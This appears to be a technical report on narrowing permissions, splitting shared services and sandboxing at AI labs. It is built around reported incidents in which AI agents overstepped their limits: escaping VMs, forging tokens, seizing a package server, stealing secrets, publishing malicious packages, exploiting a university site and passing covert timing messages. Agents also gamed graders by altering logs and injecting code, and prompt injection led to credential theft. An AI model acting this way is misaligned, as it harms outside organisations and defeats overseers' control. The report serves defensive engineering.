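After the migration, engineers will keep adding permissions for urgent experiments, new tools and repairs. If they add 20 standing grants a week and nobody removes any, the lab will have 1,040 more after a year. If each grant expires after 90 days, the number levels off at about 257, which is the rate of new grants multiplied by how long each one lasts. If owners renew half of the grants each time they expire, the average life doubles and the total rises to about 514. Automatic renewal would cancel the benefit, so owners should have to give a reason and show recent use to renew a grant.

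Even with an expiry date, a dangerous grant can do harm in its first 90 days. A lab that keeps its roles and bindings in version control can check every proposed change by recalculating the map of reach with the change included. The check fails if any new account could reach weights, secrets or the control plane. A simpler search for wildcards would miss a narrow-looking binding that lets an account start pods in the wrong namespace. Some engineers will change the live cluster directly, so admission control has to apply similar rules there.

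New accounts need an owner from the start. In the November 2025 figures, Microsoft's tools recorded about 80% of the company's code repositories and build pipelines when they were created, and the rest within 24 hours. Google requires peer review of both code and job configurations for most production services, and lists managed exceptions, with their business reasons, in a risk register. Google also studies each request for emergency or temporary access to see whether a safer tool could make similar requests unnecessary. In a lab, five requests a month for the same storage area would suggest that a job is missing a permission it legitimately needs.

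### What Google, Netflix, Microsoft and a healthcare pipeline measured

The published migrations show that large organisations can remove a great deal of access. Their figures do not show how many breaches this prevented.

| Migration | Change | Reported result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Zero Touch Prod | Automation and proxies replace direct staff access | About 13% of relevant outages were preventable | Accidents, estimated from reports on past outages |
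| Netflix's Repokid | Software removes unused AWS permissions | Unused applications end up with no permissions | Permissions |
| Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative | Applications move to narrower access | 78% of the high-privilege reduction programme complete by November 2025 | Progress towards the company's own target |
| McKinnon's healthcare pipeline | Each file gets its own credential | Maximum exposure falls from 90 days to 900 seconds | The design's time limit |

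Czapiński and Wolafka estimated Google's 13% by judging which outages in a sample of past reports the new controls would have prevented or reduced, then extrapolating to all the reports. They said the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adoption. Their argument for the programme was also about accidents, which become more likely as the number of engineers grows. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, a team of 14 has a 1.4% chance of at least one, and a team of 1,400 has a 75% chance.

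The Google case is also less relevant to service accounts than it looks. A production role at Google is an identity that runs workloads, much like a service account. Staff used to be permanent members of these roles and could run code with the roles' permissions. Now they request membership, another person approves it, and it typically lasts less than a day. This limits who can act as the role, but the role's own workloads can keep their permissions at all times.

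*Netflix's layered approach to reducing risk of credential compromise* (McPeak) describes removing unused permissions as one of several measures. Netflix also divided its systems among separate AWS accounts to contain damage, and replaced static keys with short-lived ones. If credential thefts fell afterwards, it would be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

Microsoft's effort is the largest. According to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024), the company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its most urgent security work, only part of which concerned permissions. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed five of 28 objectives as nearing completion. By the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target, another three were close, and the company had removed 1.4 million unused applications.

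One of its measures is the share of credentials that an intruder cannot use to cross from one environment into another. This share rose from about 94% in April 2025 to about 98% in November and 98.7% in July 2026. The percentage counts every credential equally, but a single credential can open several clusters, as Hugging Face's connector credential did. A lab that had isolated 98.7% of its credentials could still have one like that in the remaining 1.3%, so the highest-ranked accounts are worth reporting separately.

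The healthcare pipeline is closest to this section's design because it gives temporary credentials to software. It also had to meet the US government's strict rules for sensitive cloud data. But its jobs are short. McKinnon describes a system that destroys credentials milliseconds after each file arrives, so a lab can learn little from it about renewing credentials over a 60-day run.

Even a company that published its breach counts might not be able to show that the migration had an effect. Suppose it normally has two serious breaches a year and the migration halves the rate. Over three years it would expect three breaches instead of six, but it would have a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer even if the migration made no difference. A lab could find out sooner by staging attacks. It could give a test team control of one evaluation pod before and after the migration, and record whether the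 team reaches the weights and how long it takes.

### Slower research and workarounds

Researchers have reason to worry that moving to temporary access will slow them down, since much of an AI lab's work is at an early stage. D'Antoni and colleagues accept that broad permissions help developers move fast early in a project. Google likewise says that its rule on reviewed code can slow the early stages of new systems and experiments that involve no sensitive data, and that some workloads will always have to run without it.

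Controls that annoy people may also fail. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers who lack a good test environment will test in production and get around its controls. They describe the classic practice of giving staff a second, more secure workstation for production work. In their experience, users wanted much the same features on both machines, and the arrangement was expensive and hard to maintain once managers turned their attention elsewhere.

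Researchers in a lab might copy a checkpoint to a folder with looser rules, keep an idle pod running because it still has access, or run everything under the last account that still has broad permissions. Any of these workarounds would defeat the migration even while its statistics improved. To detect them, the lab can look for copies of weights outside approved storage and for accounts that suddenly run many more kinds of job. Czapiński and Wolafka also suggest measuring how often people use emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

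The evidence on the other side comes mostly from the people who built the controls. McPeak said that Netflix's developers kept their speed because software removed the permissions without any work on their part. Google reported that preventing outages saved more than the programme cost. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that engineers' sentiment about security had risen nine points since February 2024, but that measures attitudes, not how fast they work. None of these is an independent measurement of research speed.

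People disagree partly because they have different controls in mind. Waiting for a colleague's approval can take a researcher an afternoon, whereas getting automatic credentials in McKinnon's pipeline took a fraction of a second. Barrett and colleagues recommend strict limits for sensitive data and a more relaxed approach elsewhere. For example, they say that broad access to source code helps engineers learn and fix problems outside their own area. A lab could likewise require human approval only for bulk copies of weights and changes to the control plane. It could also measure how long researchers take to start a new kind of experiment before and after each batch of the migration, and pause if that time increases.

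## Removing or splitting services that many workloads share

An evaluation job with narrow permissions may still be able to reach the internet and write to storage if it can send requests to a package server that can do both. Giving the job a half-hour credential for the server doesn't fix this, because the server holds its own permissions all day and uses them for any caller. An engineer working out what a job can do therefore has to include whatever each shared service will do at the job's request.

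### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of a less privileged caller. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's compiler collected statistics about how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own directory, so engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because it had permission to write in that directory.

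Hardy explains why the compiler could not just check file names. People had good reasons to send output to other directories, so banning that would have broken a useful feature. Banning output to the compiler's own directory would have blocked people who had a right to use it, and banning output to the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

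The compiler had authority from its user and authority of its own, but could not specify which it was using for each file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and permit their holder to use it. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, give a modern version in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file itself and passes the open file along. A user without permission to open the billing file therefore can't pass it to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks.

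OpenAI's package server was a confused deputy when agents used its outbound access to fetch web pages. A lab could apply Hardy's solution by having the scheduler sign a list of the packages each job needs and having the server fetch only those. The credential broker described earlier is also a shared service with broad permissions, so it checks each request against the job queue.

### Five services compared

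Not every shared service is a confused deputy. The table covers five that an AI lab is likely to run.

| Service | Whose authority it uses | What a caller can make it do | Can callers exchange messages through it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server | Its own, to fetch and store packages | Fetch an outside file and serve it to other jobs | Yes, if they can upload files, create folders or fill the cache |
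| Web cache | Its own outbound access | Send a request to a website | Yes, through any website that accepts writes |
| Secrets manager | The caller's, to decide what to return | Return every secret the caller's role covers | Only if they can write to the same secret |
| Build system | Usually its own | Run code the caller submits | Yes, through stored build results |
| Log collector | Its own, to write to log storage | Store text | Only if they can also read the logs |

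A package server can also spread one caller's files to others. Beginning on 9 July, an agent at OpenAI sent requests that the package server interpreted inconsistently. The server fetched a container image that agents had prepared but stored it under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that another workload ran the substituted image. If one had, the agent's code would have run in a container that the agent had no permission to change.

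OpenAI's web cache was supposed to let research jobs read internet content under central controls, but it also forwarded requests that created or changed content. On 26 May, agents used it with leaked user tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, then set up a small program there to relay their traffic. One of their first requests through the relay was a Google search. If the cache had accepted only requests to read pages, it would have stopped the agents from creating the repository and the relay.

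A secrets manager usually checks the caller's own permissions before it returns anything, so it usually isn't a confused deputy. Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager. Splitting it would have protected some of those secrets only if the credentials had worked on just one of the parts, and narrower roles would have given the same protection.

Build systems are riskier because their purpose is to run other people's code. Arab48's *وكلاء "أوبن إيه آي" تجاوزوا مهامهم وعبثوا بمنصة "رابيجيمز* (2026) reports researchers' findings that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents published packages whose code ran on the machines of RubyDoc.info, a public service that generates documentation for Ruby packages. The code collected public information from the internet and republished it where the agents could read it. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved and said they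 were looking for public information for harmless tasks. At Hugging Face, the agents' draft pull request was enough to make the company's build system run code that contacted an outside address.

A log collector is the easiest of the five to make safe, because jobs only need to add entries. It should take each job's identity from the platform, since a job that fills in its own name could write entries under another job's name. It should also block changes to old entries. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors relied on.

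### Counting the connections

OpenAI intended its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation runs. One writable service was enough to connect them.

If n workloads can all read and write on the same service, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them can exchange data. For 1,000 workloads, that is 499,500 pairs. If the lab divides them into 50 groups of 20 and gives each group a separate service, each group has 190 pairs, and the total falls by 98% to 9,500. An intruder in one workload can then exchange data with 19 others instead of 999.

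The groups must share no other service that their jobs can write to. If jobs in two groups can also write to a second service, that service adds 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. If all 50 groups share it, the total returns to 499,500. OpenAI's chronology records agents holding a two-way exchange on a second package server on 17 June, so adding a server does not separate jobs that can reach both.

Shared files also let a job leave messages for jobs that run after it ends. In the hypothetical lab with 18,000 jobs a day, a service that keeps files for 30 days connects 540,000 jobs, or about 146 billion pairs, though messages can only travel forward in time. If the lab runs jobs in groups of 20 and erases each group's storage when its last job ends, the 30-day total falls to about 5.1 million pairs. Erasing the cache in OpenAI's package server between runs would also have destroyed the leftover signing key.

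A pair count measures only how many routes exist, so it leaves out how likely anyone is to use them and what models have already learned. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the earlier board was running. Separate storage would not have removed what they had learned by then.

### Options and their costs

| Option | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
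|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the service | Its authority, storage and outbound access | Whatever the jobs use instead | Jobs that need it fail until engineers change them |
| Make it read-only | Messages in uploaded files and folder names | Outbound access, if it fetches packages on request | Engineers have to load new packages |
| Give each group its own copy | Messages between groups | Messages within a group, and each copy's outbound access | More servers to run and upgrade |
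| Require each caller's own identity | Shared and anonymous logins | The service's own authority, and flaws in its checks | Changes to every job that uses it |
| Put packages in images beforehand | The need for a package server while jobs run | The system that builds the images | New images whenever packages change |

Removing a job's upload rights does not always make its access to a package server read-only. Many package servers fetch a package from the internet when somebody first requests it, then keep a copy, so a job can change what the server stores by requesting something new. Another job can detect the change by timing its own requests, because stored packages arrive faster. With 1,000 rarely used packages, one job could pass another 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text. A job could also send a message outside the lab by requesting a package with an invented name, because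 the server would pass the name on to a public site. To prevent both, the lab has to fill the server in advance and turn off fetching on request.

Giving each caller its own identity helps responders trace and cut off a single job, but does not by itself fix a confused deputy. If a server identifies the caller as `eval-runner` but still fetches any address the caller requests, the separate identity only improves the server's records. The server also has to check whether that caller is allowed to have the package it requested.

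Putting packages into container images works well when engineers know beforehand which packages a job needs. The download volume is small. If the packages add 2 GB to an image, the lab rebuilds the image once a week, and each of 1,000 machines keeps a copy, the machines would download an extra 2 TB a week. If 18,000 jobs a day each installed 200 MB from a package server instead, they would download about 25 TB a week.

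Maintaining separate images takes more work. With 40 kinds of evaluation and one image for each, weekly rebuilds come to 2,080 images a year, and a security fix in a common library requires rebuilding every image that contains it. The build system still needs outbound access, but it runs recipes that engineers have reviewed, while no model is choosing commands. Evaluations that test whether a model can find and install the right software are harder to accommodate. Engineers can give the model a large fixed collection of packages, but it then has fewer ways to succeed or fail than in ordinary use.

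Images are the best default for jobs that run model-written commands. Those that need more choice can use a read-only server filled in advance. Separate copies make sense when the jobs in a group have to share files. Researchers' ordinary jobs can probably keep using a central server if each job has its own identity.

### What makes a service fragile

Most of the weaknesses in OpenAI's package server came from features that a job downloading packages does not need.

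- **Old endpoints.** An endpoint is an address at which a service accepts one kind of request. The server's old endpoint for renewing tokens accepted a forged administrator token that agents sent with a genuine renewal token, and returned a valid one.
- **Plug-ins that run code.** The server let administrators install scripts to extend it. Agents who had gained administrator rights used the scripts to run commands on the server.
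- **Anonymous access.** Agents rebuilt their message board and obtained year-long tokens without using the shared login.
- **Broad rights in the cluster.** The agents' activity on 19 July spread from the package server's node to control of the whole cluster. A package server has no obvious need to create pods or read secrets, so engineers can give its service account no roles and run it on a machine that holds nothing else.

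Supporting many package formats adds another risk because each format needs its own code. The agents who stole the signing key used a flaw in how the server processed Ruby packages. A lab whose evaluations use only Python doesn't need the code for Ruby.

JFrog, the developer of the Artifactory software that OpenAI was running, published 43 security advisories for it on four dates between 27 July and 28 August 2026. Eight describe an attacker who has not logged in or is using anonymous access, and at least six describe flaws that let callers make the server send requests it should not. One flaw could make the server issue an anonymous token even when an administrator had turned anonymous access off. This might explain the tokens that agents obtained on 9 July, though OpenAI's report does not make the connection.

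The most serious advisory, from 28 August, covers a flaw that may let anyone with network access to a server on default settings become its administrator. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were already exploiting it. A lab that had given every job its own identity with narrow permissions would still have been exposed, because the flaw bypasses the login.

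### From repair to removal at OpenAI

OpenAI first tried to repair the package server. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just under 47 hours after it came online. The repair had closed the route OpenAI knew about but left the server with outbound access and a large amount of code that agents could test.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory, and later removed the server from that environment. It also deleted the private network links between research containers and the web cache, and at first blocked outbound access for every workload.

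OpenAI's August report made this a general rule. Services that high-risk workloads can still reach must be "isolated, restricted, or replaced" so that they do not offer a weaker route around the sandbox. The rule permits shared services, and high-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific tasks. The report does not name a replacement for installing packages.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives a more useful test for a shared service. OpenAI says it designed its new network controls so that no single compromised workload or supporting service can provide unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. The old package server would have failed this test because its own outbound access was enough to provide unauthorised access. An engineer can apply the test to any service by assuming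 an intruder controls it and listing what the intruder could then contact.

OpenAI says the wider security work brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but doesn't say how much of this came from removing shared services. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Many were still paused in mid-August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also lists retiring shared internal services among the company's changes.

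### Central patching and the services that remain

JFrog draws a different lesson from the breach in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). It calls the speed of repair the leading security factor and says it can protect customers of its hosted service immediately, while those who run their own servers need more time. JFrog sells the hosted service, but its point about upgrades is fair. In its advisories, it tells cloud customers they don't need to do anything and tells everyone else to install a new version.

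A lab with 50 copies would have had to make 200 upgrades for the four dates, compared with four for a single server. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of failing unnoticed, a round of 50 has a 39% chance of leaving at least one copy vulnerable. However, each copy serves only 20 of the 1,000 workloads, so the expected number left on a vulnerable server is 10 (50 × 1% × 20), the same as with a single server (1% × 1,000). Splitting therefore makes it more likely that some workloads are left on a vulnerable server, but much less likely that all of them are. Engineers can reduce the extra work by building all the copies from one image and replacing them automatically.

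Fast patching also does little about flaws that nobody has reported. Identical copies of a service all contain the same unknown flaw, and agents running the same model might find it independently in several groups. But splitting the service would make it harder for them to share what they learned. In OpenAI's chronology, agents shared instructions for making the package server send requests at 06:32 on 26 June and took administrator rights at 20:15 that day. The report does not show that one led to the other, but agents were clearly using the server to teach each other how to attack it.

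A single server is easier to monitor than 50 copies, but a lab can get most of this benefit by sending the copies' logs to one collector. A drawback of moving to a vendor's hosted server is that sandboxed jobs would need a connection to a system outside the lab.

Removing a service can move the dependency elsewhere, as later events at OpenAI showed. On 20 September, two months after the company began removing the package server, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot through DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services this way. Almost every program uses DNS, so OpenAI restricted it instead of removing it, limiting requests to a short list of domains and record types. It also added blocks at two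 independent levels, either of which should have been enough to stop the incident.

The earlier removal is still useful because a DNS server has no upload folder and runs no plug-ins, and a short list can cover most of its legitimate uses. When a lab removes a service, it should check where the jobs' requests go next and prefer a replacement that does less.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes OpenAI's replacement for live web access, an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages that agents can browse without contacting live sites. OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October and says live internet access is unnecessary for training and for most evaluations. Agents can still read stored pages, but they can't post to websites or use them as relays.

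Agents may still share hardware after a lab splits the services they use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes using the company's strongest models to attack its new defences. Engadget reports that these agents passed messages by changing what was in a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. The processor acted as a shared service they could write to, though it gave them no stored files or internet connection. OpenAI added monitoring checks for models that try to collaborate. To remove the channel altogether, a lab would have to stop running separate tasks on the same processor, which would leave some of its hardware idle.

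## Isolating outside code and keeping credentials away from it

After a lab narrows the permissions of its shared services, its jobs still have to run code the lab doesn't trust. That code can attack the machine it runs on, and it can use or copy any credential it can read. Stronger isolation protects the machine. It is often simpler to protect credentials by keeping them out of the sandbox, since most sandboxes don't need any.

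### What counts as outside code

Outside code is any code that the lab's engineers did not write and review. This includes popular third-party packages, since few labs read everything they install. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during an evaluation that should have had no internet access. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the package where the company's credentials were within reach, and the package's hidden code copied them. Claude then used the credentials to get into more of the company's systems.

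A script written by a model also counts as outside code, unless an engineer reads it before it runs. Clicking "approve" is weak evidence that the engineer read it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts.

Dataset files are harder to classify as outside code. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's workers with two kinds. One used a feature of the HDF5 data format that lets a file keep part of its contents in another file. OpenAI explains that the agent pointed this feature at the worker's own settings, so the worker loaded its credentials as if they were data and returned them. This attack ran no outside code. The other kind hid outside code in a text template, as an expression that made the worker execute a command when it filled the template in.

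A program that grades a model's answers doesn't count as untrusted code, because engineers wrote and reviewed it, but a malicious answer can still exploit a flaw in it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to trick graders by injecting malicious code into the evaluator's container. Since August, OpenAI has required stronger isolation both for untrusted code and for software that an intruder could compromise through model outputs.

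The definition therefore identifies the code to distrust, but it doesn't cover every program that a lab should isolate. A lab should also isolate any program that reads files or text from an untrusted source, a rule that would have covered Hugging Face's workers in both attacks. These files include settings files. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the simplest case, Claude Code started up and ran a command from the project's settings file.

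### Containers and virtual machines

The containers on a node share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. A container hides other programs' files and processes from the code inside it, but that code normally sends its requests straight to the kernel. If the code exploits a flaw in the kernel, it can gain control of the node and everything else running on it.

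A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware supplied by a program called a hypervisor. Code that exploits a flaw in that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must exploit another flaw, usually in the hypervisor, which has far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel.

Anthropic runs code for its chat product in containers that use gVisor, a program that handles most of a container's requests itself, so few reach the host's kernel. For Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, it uses a full virtual machine. Two of that machine's six main isolation mechanisms work outside its kernel, so they would keep working even if an agent gained root inside the machine.

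Virtual machines separate jobs from one another only if each job has its own. If 30 containers share one virtual machine, a job that exploits the machine's kernel also controls the other 29. Hypervisors can also have flaws. Engadget reports that when OpenAI used its own agents to attack its defences this autumn, the agents escaped from virtual machines, and the company disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several virtual machine products.

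The extra isolation uses little computing time. If a virtual machine takes five seconds longer to start than a container, the hypothetical lab's 18,000 daily jobs would use an extra 25 hours of machine time, about 0.1% of what 1,000 machines provide in a day. Lost visibility is a bigger problem, because Cowork's virtual machine appears to security software on the host as a single opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A lab could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but code that gained root there could switch it off.

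### Credentials on the host

A container escape is dangerous mostly because it exposes the credentials on the node. If the node runs 30 pods under 30 different service accounts, code that escapes from one pod can act as all 30 accounts and as the node, however narrow the original pod's permissions are.

Code in a sandbox can also read a credential without escaping if engineers have mounted it, which means making a file or folder on the host visible inside the sandbox. People often do this so that a tool works without further setup. A virtual machine does not protect against this, because code can read a mounted file without exploiting a flaw.

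In a February 2026 test, a researcher on Anthropic's security-testing team persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters that detect instructions contrary to the user's wishes could not help, because these instructions came from the user. Either blocking the outbound connection or keeping the credentials folder out of the agent's reach would have stopped the theft.

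Even a harmless folder mounted from the host can contain a symbolic link, which is a shortcut to another location on the host. Anthropic warns that software must work out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow access, or a link in a permitted folder can expose a forbidden folder.

### A proxy that adds the credential

Code in a sandbox can use a protected system without holding a credential for it. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, adds the credential and passes the request on. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a cloud version of Claude Code whose sandbox never contains sensitive credentials such as signing keys or git logins.

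Suppose an agent in the hypothetical lab has to fix a bug in a private repository called `eval-tools`. The job queue records the task as job 8102.

1. The launcher starts a virtual machine whose only network connection leads to the proxy. It registers that connection as belonging to job 8102, which may read `eval-tools` and send changes to one branch, a separate copy of the code named `job-8102`.
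2. The agent writes a fix and runs the usual command to send it to the code server. The request leaves the virtual machine without a credential.
3. The proxy identifies the job from the connection, because code in the sandbox could write any job number into the request. It deletes any credential that the code has added.
4. The proxy compares the action, repository and branch with the job's grant. If the agent had tried to change the main branch, the proxy would have refused and logged the attempt.
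5. The proxy gets a temporary credential from the broker, adds it to the request and sends both to the code server.
6. The server accepts the change. The proxy removes the credential from the reply if the server has repeated it there, then returns the rest to the sandbox.

The proxy cannot check a request that only the code server can decrypt. Engineers usually solve this by making programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again for its destination. Some programs reject unfamiliar certificates and will fail until an engineer configures them to accept the proxy's.

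### Stealing the key and misusing the request

| Attempt by code in the sandbox | If the sandbox holds the key | If the proxy adds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the key and use it elsewhere | Works until the key expires | Fails, because there is no key to copy |
| Change another repository | Works if the key covers it | Fails, because the grant names one repository |
| Upload files to an intruder's account with the intruder's key | Works if the sandbox can connect to the service | Fails, because the proxy deletes the intruder's key |
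| Send malicious code to the permitted branch | Works | Works |
| Hide stolen data in a permitted change | Works | Works |

An intruder without a key can still misuse the requests the proxy allows, for example by pushing malicious code to a permitted branch. That code might do nothing until an engineer merges it, or it might run at once if the lab's build system tests every branch automatically. The build system should therefore keep its own credentials away from these tests.

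An outside researcher reported a real attack on Claude Cowork, whose network filter allowed connections to Anthropic's own service because the product needed them to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an intruder's key for that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the intruder's account. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means allowing every function available there.

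Unlike the design above, Anthropic's fix puts the new proxy inside the virtual machine, where it passes only requests that carry the machine's own session token. Anthropic chose this location because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. The proxy blocks requests that use an intruder's key, but code that gained root inside the virtual machine might change the proxy or copy the token. A proxy on the host could also identify which virtual machine sent a request, and would be harder to tamper with.

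Some misuse involves no credential. The Israeli news site ynet describes a case in which Anthropic asked Claude to do a scientific analysis with a tool on a university's website. The tool returned an error, so Claude exploited a flaw in the site and ran the calculation on the university's server. Anthropic says the real-world effects of this and similar cases were minimal, but it has ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

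Limits on quantity reduce the harm that permitted requests can do. If the proxy allows 20 changes per job, each up to 1 MB, one job can leak at most 20 MB. Leaking a 500 GB checkpoint would take at least 25,000 jobs. But a password fits in one change, so quantity limits protect weights much better than they protect secrets.

The proxy needs protection because it can get credentials for every job. It should run on a different machine from the sandboxes, or code that escapes a sandbox onto the host could read the proxy's memory. It should also contain little new code. Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up but its custom proxy failed.

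### Whose permissions an agent uses

An agent that works for a person can use that person's account or its own. If it uses the account of a researcher who can read and change 60 repositories, it can read and change all 60 too. The logs then show only the researcher's name, and responders cannot cut off the agent's access without also cutting off the researcher's.

A separate account solves the logging and cut-off problems, but creates another if many people share the agent. An agent that serves 200 researchers needs access to everything any of them might ask for. A researcher who cannot open a repository could then ask the agent to read it, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

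A lab can avoid both problems by combining the limits. Let U be what the user may do, A what the agent's own role allows, and T what the task requires. The agent should get

G = U ∩ A ∩ T,

which is only what appears in all three. If the agent's role covers 25 of the researcher's 60 repositories and the task names one of those 25, the agent gets one. The researcher gains nothing by going through the agent, and the agent gains nothing from the researcher's other access. The credential should name both, so that the logs show who asked and what acted.

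Anthropic has not settled the general question and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two identities. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay in the host's protected password store. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session, and the company can revoke that token without affecting the user's credentials.

U and A can come from ordinary roles, but somebody has to write T for every task. Since an agent's needs are hard to list in advance, the lab can start with a small grant based on the type of task and make the agent request anything more. Even simple distinctions help. For example, Cowork can open a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would let an agent reorganise a researcher's notes without losing any.

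A lab can also divide a task among several agents, each with narrower permissions. An agent that reads untrusted web pages needs no write access and can pass its findings to one that does. Anthropic warns that the receiving agent may trust these findings more than the original page. A malicious instruction that remains in the findings would then run with the second agent's permissions, so the proxy must still check what that agent does.

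Human approval of each step is a poor substitute for a narrow grant, as the 93% approval rate suggests. Anthropic reports that a sandbox around Claude Code cut the number of prompts by 84%, because the tool no longer asked about actions that could do little harm. The company also offers a mode in which a model, instead of the user, reviews commands. The model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of those that go beyond the agent's task, and only the grant limits what the missed commands can do.

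Research and standards still lag behind this problem. The 2026 papers discussed earlier propose grants that change with the task and a separate decision on each action. Anthropic points to current standards efforts including a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards institute, and guidance on adopting AI agents from six government agencies led by Australia's cybersecurity centre. The published measurements mostly count prompts, blocked commands and poor tool choices, and do not establish how much damage narrower grants prevent in ordinary use.

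### What OpenAI and Anthropic now require

After the July breaches, OpenAI began requiring high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers restrict each sandbox's network connections, one at the sandbox and the other in the cluster's infrastructure. Further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network limits. An agent that gains root on its virtual machine may be able to rewrite any rules enforced there, so the cluster's layer has to work without relying on the virtual machine. In August, OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to cyber-related workloads and to those involving Astra, then an unreleased model.

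Anthropic's rules of 31 August apply to organisations that run cyber evaluations on its pre-release models with reduced safeguards, and the company says it follows them internally. By default, each evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's API. The API keys must stay outside the sandbox, and evaluators must verify this configuration before every evaluation.

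Before starting, evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it should stop and report it. Evaluators should also check that every task is solvable, since agents often look for another way to complete a task when its target is offline.

The verification rule responds to the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Its evaluation partner, Irregular, had supplied machines with an open internet connection, and each company had misunderstood the arrangement. Keeping the API keys outside would not have prevented the break-ins, because Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Trying to open an outside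 website before each run would probably have revealed the mistake.

Other evaluators have had similar trouble. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond their intended boundaries. Several labs may use the same evaluation company, so one mistake there could expose models from all of them.

A verification test can only detect the openings it checks for. A script that only tries to load a website will pass an environment that blocks web traffic but allows DNS requests. Evaluators should test each type of connection from inside the sandbox, using the same account as the model. They should also test something that should work, because failures caused by a broken script could be mistaken for a sealed environment.

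### When two layers fail together

Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. If each layer has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, adding a second layer cuts the chance that the whole defence fails from 1% to 0.01%.

That multiplication is wrong if something can disable both layers at once. Let p be each layer's chance of failing by itself and c the chance of a common cause. The chance that both fail is

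c + (1 − c)p².

With p at 1% and c at 0.5%, the total is 0.51%, or 51 times the estimate for independent layers. Adding a third layer that the same cause can disable lowers the total only to about 0.50%, while keeping two layers and reducing c to 0.05% lowers it to 0.06%. Engineers would therefore do better to look for the shared weakness than to add another layer that has it.

If a single service account can configure both the sandbox's network rules and the cluster's firewall, one stolen credential or bad update can open both. The map of what each account can reach will show any such account, and the lab can split it into two that different teams control. The layers might also fail together because they share a kernel or software library, or because each team assumes, without testing, that somebody else has closed the connection.

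Assuming that controls fail at random also underestimates an intruder who can keep trying. OpenAI argues that independent controls force a group of agents to get past all of them at once, but in July its agents defeated some of them one after another, first the virtual machine and then, through the package server, the network controls.

Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 1% chance of success. An agent that must beat both layers in the same attempt has about a 6% chance of succeeding within 600 attempts. If it can keep its progress between attempts, it can spend 300 attempts on each layer in turn and has about a 90% chance of getting through both.

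Layers therefore work best when a failed attack makes the agent lose its progress. Anthropic now uses a classifier that detects apparent escape attempts, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Destroying the sandbox after each run has a similar effect, as long as agents cannot leave notes for later runs in a shared service.

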